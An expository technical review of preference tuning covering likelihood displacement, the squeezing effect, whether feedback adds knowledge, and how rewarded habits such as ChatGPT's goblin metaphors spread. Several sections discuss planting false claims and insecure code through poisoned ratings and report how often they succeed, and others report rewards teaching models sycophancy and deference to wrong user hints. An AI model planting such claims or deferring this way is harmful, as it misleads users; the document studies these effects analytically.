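$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\log\pi(y_w) = c\,\Big[m - \big(1-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)\big)\langle W_w, W_l\rangle - \sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\langle W_z,\, W_w - W_l\rangle\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is training time, $c$ is positive, $W$ is a token's vector, and the sum covers all tokens except the two in the pair. The term $m$ is never negative and includes the gain from changing the tokens' vectors. The second term lowers the preferred answer's probability when its vector is similar to the rejected answer's. The third lowers it when the vectors of likely tokens point in the direction $W_w - W_l$, as the vector for "Yes" does in the example.

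This result is proved for a simplified model in which training can adjust each hidden vector freely. In a real network, the hidden vectors come from shared layers, so whether the result holds for large models needs to be measured.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues turned a similar theorem into a score, which they call CHES. They add up the model's hidden vectors along each answer, giving $H_w$ and $H_l$, and compute

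$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts displacement. It simplifies the theorem by setting a large set of coefficients to 1, when they can be anything from −2 to 2. Razin and colleagues tested whether the simplified score still predicted displacement by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The preferred answers always lost more probability in the groups with higher scores, and they gained probability in the groups with low scores. An earlier explanation, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement.

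In the most practical test, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They had each model write two answers to every request and marked a refusal as better than compliance. The models already refused most of the time, and more than 70 per cent of the judgements were between two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even though no judgement had favoured compliance over refusal.

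Displacement might also explain part of the gap between how the model ranked answers and what it wrote in Wu and colleagues' DPO experiment. The two answers in each planted pair were similar, which is when displacement is a risk. Wu and colleagues did not report whether the preferred answers lost probability, which would settle the question.

It is less likely to explain the gap under KTO, which Razin and colleagues did not test. A thumbs-up comes with no rejected answer, so the change in the rated answer's log probability contains only the term with $\lVert g\rVert^2$ and can't be negative for a small enough step. Other ratings in the same update can still lower that log probability, especially thumbs-downs on similar answers.

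### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland proposed a different mechanism, the squeezing effect, which occurs when training pushes down an answer that is already unlikely. Because of the softmax, the push lowers the rejected token's logit and raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely token's logit rises the most.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.099 and 0.001, and training pushes down the last one with a step size of 1. The logits change by +0.7, +0.2, +0.099 and −0.999, and the new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.0002. The rejected token had almost no probability to lose, so most of the top token's gain comes from the two tokens that nobody rejected. If one of those was the preferred answer, the judgement may have made it less likely.

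DPO's strength factor does not prevent this, because it depends on how far the pair has moved from the reference model, not on how likely the rejected answer is. At the start of training, a rejected answer with a probability of one in a billion gets the same strength, 0.5, as one with a probability of a half. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also argues that the factor is often too weak to suppress the push from rejected answers that are already easy to rule out.

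Ren and Sutherland proved that squeezing occurs in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, but their evidence for language models is experimental. During DPO, nearly all the answers they tracked became less probable, including the preferred ones. The exception was the text formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position, whose average log probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found the same pattern when training on preferences between computer programs.

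The two accounts disagree about how much squeezing explains. Razin and colleagues proved that in a linear model with one prompt, one-token answers and a fixed hidden vector, the preferred answer cannot lose probability, because the push toward it outweighs the squeezing. They conclude that displacement occurs only if the hidden vectors move. Ren and Sutherland consider the two sets of conclusions compatible. Both can be right, because the proof covers training on only one prompt, and in a real network squeezing may still determine where the probability goes once displacement has begun.

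Preferred answers can also lose probability for a statistical reason, which Rafailov and colleagues gave in 2024 and *MaPPO* (2025) summarises. If answers come from the reference model, their average log probability can only fall when the policy moves away from that model, because the average change is the negative of a KL divergence. The argument assumes a random sample of the reference model's answers, whereas preferred answers have been chosen over others, so it makes a fall in their probability likely but not inevitable.

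Squeezing would often make a claim harder to plant. When someone asks about an invented animal, the model's likeliest answer before tuning may be that it knows of no such animal. Pushing down unlikely answers would then make that denial even more likely. This is consistent with the weak DPO result for the animal, where the free-generation rate was 5 per cent, but no experiment has tested the connection.

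### Remedies

Ren and Sutherland recommend fine-tuning the model on both answers before DPO, including the one it will later learn to reject. This makes the rejected answer less unlikely, so that pushing it down squeezes the other answers less. When ChatGPT compared the resulting models with ones trained the usual way, it preferred the new method's answers 47 per cent of the time before DPO, 69 per cent after four passes and 67 per cent after six. Claude's figures were 47, 60 and 54 per cent. Using answers that the model has just written should have a similar benefit, since these are rarely very unlikely. Displacement can still happen, though, as it did in the refusal experiment, which used the models' own answers.

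Another approach adds an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues proved that this term, with weight $\lambda$, adds a push of $\lambda\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, and in their experiment it stopped the fall in refusals. *MaPPO* instead weakens the push on the rejected answer.

Choosing better pairs worked best in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the models then refused more often than with the extra fine-tuning term. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Training on the full set made the models refuse less often, the opposite of what was intended. The pairs they kept tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so each judgement showed the model whether to refuse or comply.

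These tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the same remedies may not be needed, or may not work, in much larger ones. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless. The remedies also apply equally to ordinary and planted judgements. A method that reliably makes the preferred answer more probable would also do so when the judgement is planted, and could therefore bring what the model writes closer to what it ranks first.

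## New knowledge or a choice among available answers

Whether a planted claim counts as new knowledge depends on what tuning changed. Tuning may have made the model more likely to give an answer it already gave some of the time (selection), added a claim that the weights did not already contain (storage), or made the model rely on that claim when it works out something else (use).

### How to tell selection, storage and use apart

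Sampling the model's answers to a plain question before tuning can show whether it already gives the planted answer. If that answer appears in 5 per cent of the samples and tuning raises this to 60 per cent, selection among existing answers is enough to explain the result.

For storage, the claim should be practically absent from the answers before tuning. Afterwards the model should write it in reply to new wordings of the question, with no options to choose from. Failing this test doesn't prove that the claim is missing from the weights, because a model can store a fact and still not give it when asked. Yamamoto and Kawahara write the chance of a correct answer as a product:

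$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{given when asked} \mid \text{stored})$$

A score of 30 per cent could come from a model that has stored 30 per cent of the facts and always states them, or from one that has stored them all and states them 30 per cent of the time. A forced-choice score is even harder to interpret, because a rise shows only that the planted statement has become more likely relative to one alternative. That could happen because the model has stored something new or because it has become more likely to choose an answer it already had.

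One way to test whether a model can use a claim is to ask a question that depends on the claim but doesn't mention it, such as which continent a biologist would have to visit to study Wags. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) built such a test from 100 news events that happened after the training data for the model Llama-3 8B ended. Each event came with a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is.

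Before learning about the events, the pretrained model scored 8 per cent on the direct questions and 12 per cent on the two-step ones. A version that had practised multi-step questions scored 32 and 27 per cent. Since a model can get about a quarter of the two-step questions right without the new facts, a test of whether it can use them means little without a score from before tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues then supplied the events, through supervised fine-tuning or in the prompt, and report that the practised model learned and used them better than the pretrained one. So a model can use new facts after tuning, but these were supplied as written text, not as judgements. Hilel and colleagues asked their models what a Wag is, or which of two statements about it is correct, so they did not test whether the models could use the information.

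### The argument that preference tuning is superficial

The argument that preference tuning can't add knowledge has three premises: pretraining supplies nearly everything a model knows, a penalty keeps the tuned model close to the reference model, and each judgement carries at most one bit of information. If all three are true, it seems tuning can only pick among answers the model could already give.

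The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *LIMA*, where they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. On 300 test prompts, human judges found the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43 per cent of the time.

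This experiment used no preference data, so it supports the argument only by analogy. It also tested whether 1,000 examples can produce a good chat model, not whether they can add a fact. A few examples could be enough for good chat even if later training were able to teach new things.

Raghavendra and colleagues also found that judgements of chat quality can miss large differences in ability. They tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 examples from Zhou and colleagues and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the second 46.5 per cent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, it preferred the first copy's answers 84.4 per cent of the time and the second copy's 0.24 per cent. Formatting errors mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew.

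*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It counts a change as superficial if retraining only the model's output layer can reproduce it. Such changes were enough to make answers safer and less toxic, but they fell short of full alignment on mathematics and on questions that test truthfulness.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that the output layer is an arbitrary place to draw the line. They restate the hypothesis in bits. The complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help:

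$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that work, such as a script that unpacks a few compressed examples into the prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the pretrained model Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent on school mathematics. Without such help, none of the pretrained models they tested scored above 29.6 per cent. The length needed depends heavily on the target score, though. Getting the best possible mathematics score out of SmolLM3, a smaller pretrained model, took a program of about 6 gigabytes.

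In this form the hypothesis is compatible with teaching a model new facts, although Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't test any. A program could put the sentence about Wags into the prompt, which would take a few dozen bits on top of the fixed code. The measure is how much information an adaptation adds, and one invented fact adds very little, even though all of it is new. The Wag experiment therefore counts against the strong claim that later training can't add knowledge, but not against the weaker claim of "almost entirely in pretraining".

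The penalty for diverging from the reference model does little to stop training from changing a single fact. Suppose the reference model makes the planted statement a trillion times less probable than its usual answer. By the formula for the best policy, the two become equally probable when the statement's reward advantage reaches $\beta \ln 10^{12}$, which is about 2.8 at $\beta = 0.1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2.8 means that judges pick the statement 94 per cent of the time, and in a planted set they pick it every time.

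Yamamoto and Kawahara do derive a limit on how much stored knowledge can change. If $S$ is the share of facts that the model has stored, then under their assumptions

$$|S(\theta) - S(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})| \le L\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $L$ is a constant for how sensitive storage is to changes in the model's answers. But $S$ is an average. Among 10,000 facts, adding or losing one changes $S$ by 0.0001, which almost any limit would allow. Tuning can leave a model's knowledge intact as a whole while one claim changes completely.

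### Where the sentence came from

The one-bit limit holds for the ratings themselves. But 200 ratings that all favour the same one of two offered sentences settle only one yes-or-no question, and training needs the repetition because each update is small. The sentence about the African jungle entered training as text, both as an option in the prompt and when the answer repeated it.

KTO and DPO change the probability of the answer given the prompt, but they don't train the model to produce the prompt, so the more of an answer the prompt reveals, the less the model can learn from it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress training text with the model itself. By the same idea, a text to which the model gives probability $p$ leaves $-\log_2 p$ bits to learn. Zephyr-7B wrote the planted sentence 68 per cent of the time when the prompt offered it beside an alternative, which leaves about 0.6 bits.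 If the same sentence had 12 tokens with a typical probability of 0.1 each after a plain question (invented numbers), it would leave 40 bits, about 70 times as much.

The push on individual tokens follows the same pattern, since it is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. When the prompt contains both sentences, the model is uncertain only until it reaches the words that distinguish them, and then it copies the rest. Training therefore mostly adjusts the choice between the two sentences. After a plain question, nearly every word that describes the animal is unexpected and gets a strong push.

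The results of Hilel and colleagues fit this account. In their full-control experiment, 200 planted answers to plain questions were enough to make the model give the planted falsehood in 93 per cent of its open-ended answers, close to the forced-choice score of 97. The 93 per cent isn't broken down by type of content. In the user-only experiments, ten times as many planted examples did not change the open-ended answers about the animal and the news, and the run with 5,000 reached just 16 per cent. So the number of ratings can't explain the difference. A lenient judge can't explain it either, because GPT-4o scored the open-ended answers in both cases.

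Other differences between the experiments probably contributed. Plain training questions resemble the test questions more closely, and the gentler training in the writing tests may have weakened the user-only results. But resemblance alone doesn't explain much, since the prompts in the 5,000-example run also included the test question.

It seems that 200 examples can store a false claim under KTO if someone writes the answers. This is hardly learning from feedback, though, because a thumbs-up pushes the weights in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on the rated answer. When all the planted ratings are thumbs-ups, KTO is close to plain imitation with a different step size. The argument that preference tuning is superficial is roughly right about ratings but wrong about preference data as a whole, because the data also contain the text of the answers.

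Insecure code was the exception in the user-only experiments. It looks like a choice among available answers, since a model that has read a lot of public code can presumably already write the insecure setting.

### Rating answers that the model wrote freely

When nobody supplies the wanted sentence, a rater can only select it from the model's own replies. If the statement about Wags has a probability of one in a trillion after a plain question, a rater would have to read about a trillion replies to see it once. In principle, 40 yes-or-no questions can single out one item in a trillion, but only if each question splits the remaining possibilities in half. A rater can't ask such questions, because a thumbs-up can only choose among the replies the model gives. Most of those are variations on the same denial or guess, so the lack of different answers limits the rater long before the amount of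 information in the ratings does.

Factuality tuning, the use of preference data to make models more accurate, works within this limit. In the usual method, which Tian and colleagues used in 2023 and Lin and colleagues in 2024, researchers sample several answers from a model, score them with an automatic fact-checker, and train the model with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. The checker may consult outside sources, but what it finds affects only which answer is marked as better, so a fact that appears in none of the samples never enters the training data.

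Yuan and colleagues made this limit explicit when they built their preference pairs about single facts. They asked the model many times whether a statement was true and recorded the share of correct replies, $r$. They called the fact unknown if $r = 0$, known if $r = 1$, and potentially known in between. They trained only on the potentially known facts, with a correct reply preferred to an incorrect one. The other facts could not provide such pairs because the model's replies were either all correct or all incorrect. The user-only method of Hilel and colleagues depends on the same kind of uncertainty.

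The label "potentially known" may overstate what the model knew, however. A model that guesses on true-or-false questions will be right about half the time, so some of these facts may have been entirely new to it. For those facts, a judgement would add one bit of information, whether the statement is true, and the prompt would supply the rest.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, applied factuality tuning to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had hallucination rates 10 and 13 percentage points higher than comparable models without this reasoning. For their DPO version, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts and kept the pair that differed most in the share of correct claims, which gave them 3,700 pairs. Choosing a better and a worse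 answer out of ten conveys up to $\log_2 90$, or 6.5 bits. This is more than a single comparison conveys, but it is still only a choice among the model's own answers.

The two answers also had to be nearly the same length. More accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false claims, so without this requirement DPO would have taught the model to write less.

The same problem returned in a worse form when they replaced the fixed pairs with reinforcement learning on newly written answers. A reward for accuracy alone produced short answers with few facts. Adding a reward for detail invited irrelevant ones. Asked about a particular immigration lawyer, a model said that it had few details about his work and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The final reward therefore had three parts:

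$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the comparison answer}]$$

where $F$ is the number of correct claims in the answer and $T$ the number of all claims. The last term is $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and zero otherwise. On six benchmarks, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and the answers contained 23 per cent more correct facts.

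The prompts were synthetic questions and the answers were the model's own, so no one had written the extra facts into the training data. The gain is good evidence that models contain more correct information than they normally output and that a coarse score can elicit it, but it is no evidence that a score can add information a model lacks.

### Updating thousands of facts

To teach a model facts it did not have, Yamamoto and Kawahara first used continued pretraining (further training on ordinary text) to store the new facts, and only then trained on preference pairs. Their main test was AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for. They used 8,819 cases, each with an old fact, a new fact and the period in which each fact was true.

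Each case had four original sentences and ten paraphrases of each. Each of these 44 sentences also had a question and answer, which made 88 texts per case and 775,311 in total. The preference stage used 387,287 pairs, or about 44 per case. In each pair, the preferred answer was the correct one from this material, and the rejected answer was the model's own reply to the same question. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had to answer in its own words.

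| Training | New fact correct (%) | Old fact correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 14.7 |
| Continued pretraining | 89.2 | 87.8 |
| Continued pretraining, then ordinary DPO | 62.0 | 85.5 |
| Continued pretraining, then Style-Debiased DPO | 98.7 | 97.6 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from continued pretraining. Ordinary DPO then reversed part of that gain, even though every preferred answer was correct. In 85 per cent of the pairs the rejected answer was also correct and differed only in style, so DPO kept making true statements less likely because of how the model had phrased them. Style-Debiased DPO, which reverses the preference in those pairs to cancel the push toward a style, raised accuracy instead. The same pattern appeared in two other models. Ordinary DPO lowered overall accuracy by 36 points in Qwen3-8B, where 87 per cent of the rejected answers were correct, but by only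 about 1 point in Gemma4-E2B, where 27 per cent were correct.

These figures come from a single run judged by a language model, and the test questions used the same templates as the training sentences. The questions also ask for each fact directly, so the figures are evidence that the model stored the facts, but not that it can use them. The preferred answers also contained the facts, so the preference stage may have contributed to storing them. A run without continued pretraining would show how much that stage contributed.

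A second experiment suggests that once a model has stored knowledge, training it to select the right answer takes little data. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained a model on 449 million tokens of text about 265 articles, mostly long stories, which raised its score on multiple-choice questions about them from 41.2 to 56.2 per cent. Ordinary DPO and KTO then added almost nothing. Style-Debiased DPO raised the score to 59.2 per cent in the main run and 58.6 on average over three runs. Judging by a published curve for this kind of pretraining, matching the main run's gain with more pretraining would have taken about 409 million more tokens, around forty times as many as the preference data contained. The estimate rests on one point on that curve, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

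Honest updating used 387,287 pairs, about 2,000 times the 200 planted ratings, but it did not use more data per fact. Each case covers an old and a new fact, so the update used about 22 pairs and 44 texts for each, compared with 200 ratings for the single claim about Wags. The total is large mainly because the facts have so little in common. Learning where one footballer played teaches a model almost nothing about where another did, whereas planted examples all reinforce one claim.

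A dependable update must also meet requirements that don't apply to planting a false claim. The model has to give the new fact in reply to wordings it hasn't seen, which is the purpose of the paraphrases. Yamamoto and Kawahara cite earlier experiments in which the variety of wordings in training determined whether a model could later retrieve a fact. The model also has to keep giving the old fact when asked about the earlier period. In an earlier test of ROME, a method that edits a fact directly in the weights, a different model got 91 per cent of the new facts right but only 2 per cent of the old ones, which would still be a success for someone who wanted only to plant a single false headline.

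The 8,819 new facts would fit into about 44 kilobytes at 40 bits each (the figure from the invented example), but the continued pretraining used 19.7 million tokens. Nearly all of that text repeats the same facts in other words, so that the model can recall them however a question is worded.

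## How a rewarded habit spreads to other prompts

Yamamoto and Kawahara trained their models on about twenty sentences for each fact so that the models could recall it however someone asked. A habit of style can spread without that effort, even to prompts where nobody rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors.

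### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not look alarming at the time. The rise with GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time the company found that most of the mentions came in answers to users who had selected a personality called Nerdy, which adds instructions to the prompt, including one to use language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

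The instructions explain part of the difference. To find the rest, OpenAI compared answers its models had written during reinforcement learning that contained either word with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers containing either word. This figure shows how consistently the reward favoured those answers, but not by how much. It also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word itself or playful writing, in which the word is common. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same answer and scoring it again would distinguish the two possibilities.

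OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The absolute rise was presumably much smaller without the prompt, because the word was much rarer there. If mentions rose from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100 with the prompt, for example, the ratio in ChatGPT's traffic would imply a rise from about 1 in 7,800 to 3 in 7,800 without it.

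OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's answers as training data then reinforced the habit. Answers from reinforcement learning can end up in the data for later supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. This explanation is plausible, but reuse alone wouldn't make the habit more frequent. A model trained on a random sample of its own answers will write "goblin" about as often as before. The frequency rises only if the sample isn't random, for instance because someone kept the answers with the highest rewards, or if training on answers from one setting changes how the model writes in another.

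That second effect could be large. If the fine-tuning data had the same mix of personalities as ChatGPT's traffic, and the model learned the average rate of goblin mentions without regard to personality, mentions of goblins outside the Nerdy personality would become almost three times as common. The size of the effect is unknown because OpenAI published neither the mix nor a comparison of training with and without the reused answers.

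OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. The habit seems to have outlasted the reward, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward was still part of GPT-5.5's early training. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention any animal or creature that isn't clearly relevant to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the text.

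The goblins are evidence that a narrow reward can have wide effects, but they don't show that a few judgements are enough. OpenAI did not publish the number of rewarded answers, but reinforcement learning normally scores many, so the feedback was coarse but probably not sparse. OpenAI had also designed this reward for the purpose, whereas the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic drew partly on users' clicks.

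### Selection among answers

One explanation, from Soubki, Tan and Cranmer's *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), compares training to Dmitry Belyaev's breeding of silver foxes. Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, began breeding the foxes for tameness alone in 1959, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if training makes it more or less common even though the reward doesn't explicitly target it.

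The arithmetic is short. Suppose that a round of training multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by a weight $w(y)$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The formula for the best policy has this form, with $w = e^{r/\beta}$. Let $z(y)$ be 1 if the answer mentions a goblin and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of $z$ is the frequency of the trait. After the round, the average is $\mathbb{E}[wz]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, and it has changed by

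$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathbb{E}[wz]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[z] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to have larger weights than answers without it. This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. The trait doesn't have to cause the larger weight. If playful answers earn more reward and goblins occur mainly in playful answers, goblins become more common even if the reward doesn't depend on them.

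The full equation has a second term, $\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, which covers changes in the individuals. For a word in a text, this term is zero, because a text that contains "goblin" still contains it after training. The term can matter for traits inside the model, such as how strongly a text activates a group of neurons.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, let $p$ be its frequency, and let $w_1$ and $w_0$ be the average weights of answers with and without it. The covariance is then $p(1-p)(w_1-w_0)$, and the equation reduces to a rule about odds:

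$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{w_1}{w_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the ratio of the weights stays the same, each round multiplies the odds by the same factor. The table shows how common a trait becomes if it starts in 1 per cent of answers and its odds grow by a factor of 1.5 each round.

| Rounds | Answers with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The trait gains less than one percentage point in each of the first two rounds, which nobody reading ordinary answers would notice, but it gains almost nine points in the tenth. A trait that starts in one answer in a million takes 34 rounds to reach half of all answers.

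The preference behind this growth can be tiny. At $\beta = 0.1$, a weight ratio of 1.5 requires a reward advantage of $0.1 \ln 1.5$, or about 0.04. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges comparing two otherwise equal answers would then pick the one with the trait 51 times in 100. This assumes that training reaches the best policy in every round and that each round uses the previous round's result as its reference model. Real training usually stops well short of the best policy, but a bias that no judge would recognise in themselves can still compound into a very visible habit.

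A bias this slight shows up reliably only in a large dataset, because chance matters more in a small one. Suppose judges compare 200 pairs of answers. In each pair, only one answer has a certain trait, and the judges don't care about that trait. A split at least as uneven as 108 to 92 will still arise more than a quarter of the time. Fully fitting that split at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the favoured side by about five. Sparse feedback can therefore reward traits purely by accident, in addition to those that coarse feedback rewards because they accompany what judges prefer.

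If the model never produces the habit, $p$ is zero, so the covariance is also zero and no reward can raise the habit's frequency. This is why the claim about Wags had to come from the prompts in the user-only experiments.

The rise of goblins without the Nerdy prompt is harder to explain this way. In a lookup table, a reward given only under the Nerdy prompt would leave answers given without it at a weight of exactly 1, so the covariance for those answers would be zero.

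### Testing the equation

Soubki and colleagues define an answer's weight as the ratio of its probability after an update to its probability before. These weights average 1, so there is no need to divide by the average weight, and the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and the weight. The tests use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, or a simplified version of it. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable.

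The first test used a lookup table with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined how likely it was to earn a reward, and a trait that did not affect the reward. Soubki and colleagues varied the correlation between the trait and quality. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, as the Price equation requires. Each update changed only the prompts in the current batch, so nothing spread from one prompt to another. The trait rose across the table because each prompt came up about 250 times in training, with much the same correlation each time.

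The second test used a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and arithmetic questions with four options. The reward depended only on whether the model chose the correct option. Soubki and colleagues trained some copies of the model on prompts that included a hint from a user, such as a guess that the answer was B. The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, with separate copies trained at each rate. Other copies were trained without hints. Each run made 100 updates on 1,600 questions in total, with the model answering each question eight times, and each condition had three runs.

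They then measured how far a wrong hint could sway the model. On 512 new questions, they compared how often the model chose a given wrong option when the hint named it and when the hint named a different wrong option. The difference is 0 if the model ignores hints and 1 if it always copies them. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other conditions, the difference was close to 0.

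The threshold makes sense because a guess among four options is right 25 per cent of the time. A hint with the same accuracy is no better than guessing, while one that is right half the time is twice as good. Answers were limited to 16 tokens, which left little room to work out the arithmetic, so copying the hint was probably the most reliable way for a small model to earn the reward.

That also makes copying an odd example of a hitchhiker. It meets the definition because hints weren't part of the reward, but copying a good hint produces the correct answer, whereas floppy ears did nothing to make Belyaev's foxes tamer. The experiment shows how a reward for accuracy can teach deference to users, which is worrying, but it doesn't isolate a trait that merely accompanies success. It is also limited evidence about spread, because the test questions and the wording of the hints were new but the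 task was the same. Soubki and colleagues didn't check, for example, whether the models had also become more likely to accept a user's mistaken claim about history.

For the third test, they tracked traits inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. From 32,768 features about halfway through Qwen3.5-2B-Base, they chose the five most positively correlated with correct answers to school mathematics problems, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. They then trained the model on such problems for 20 updates. The first group of features generally became more active and the second less active, while the third stayed near its starting level overall. Most of the change happened within the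 first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

The Price equation's predictions closely matched the measured changes in all of these tests. For the internal features, predicted and measured changes from one update to the next correlated at 0.98. In the hint experiment, the final estimates were within 0.033 of the measured values.

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it has to hold for a fixed trait. The covariance of the weight $\omega$ and the trait $s$ equals $\mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s]$, and $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$ is by definition the average of the trait after the update, so the two sides can differ only through sampling error. They would have matched equally well if the trait had spread for a reason unrelated to the reward. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the equation as a way to account for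 changes between saved models rather than to forecast them. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), which sets out the same equation, calls it "an accounting correspondence, not an independent evolution law".

Two of the results are better evidence for selection than the others because they could have come out differently. The reliability of the hints determined whether the models learned to copy them, and a feature's correlation with reward before training generally predicted whether training would make it more or less active.

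*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses covariances that can be measured beforehand to forecast how features of a model's answers will respond when someone changes the reward model. In the runs used for calibration, the covariances explained 92 to 97 per cent of the response when each feature had its own constant, $\kappa$, but only 52 to 74 per cent when all five shared one. A shared constant should do nearly as well if only covariance with the reward mattered, so the difference suggests that training changes some traits more readily than others, even when the reward favours them equally. A separate exploratory analysis, based on values estimated where the runs branched off, agreed with the observed ranking of the runs early in training but not late.

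Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The aim is to let developers remove the cause of an unwanted trait. Apollo Research reports that it verified the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines, and argues that debates about why traits spread have so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

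### Features that many prompts share

The other explanation is that the hidden vectors a model computes from very different prompts can have features in common. If tuning shifts a few of these shared features, a habit will appear wherever they affect the answer, including under prompts where nobody rewarded it.

In the simplest case, tuning adds the same vector $v$ to the hidden vector of every prompt, just before the last layer. The logit of each token $a$ then rises by $\langle W_a, v\rangle$, where $W_a$ is the token's own vector in that layer. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens changes by a factor of

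$$e^{\langle W_a - W_b,\; v\rangle}$$

The prompt doesn't appear in this expression, so if the shift triples the odds of "goblin" against other words under the Nerdy prompt, it triples them under every other prompt too. For a rare word, tripling the odds very nearly triples the frequency. This matches OpenAI's finding that the word's frequency rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

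The same shift should also make words with vectors similar to that of "goblin" more likely. The trolls, ogres and raccoons fit this prediction but don't confirm it, since the reward seems to have favoured creature metaphors in general. Nobody has reported how the reward scored each word separately.

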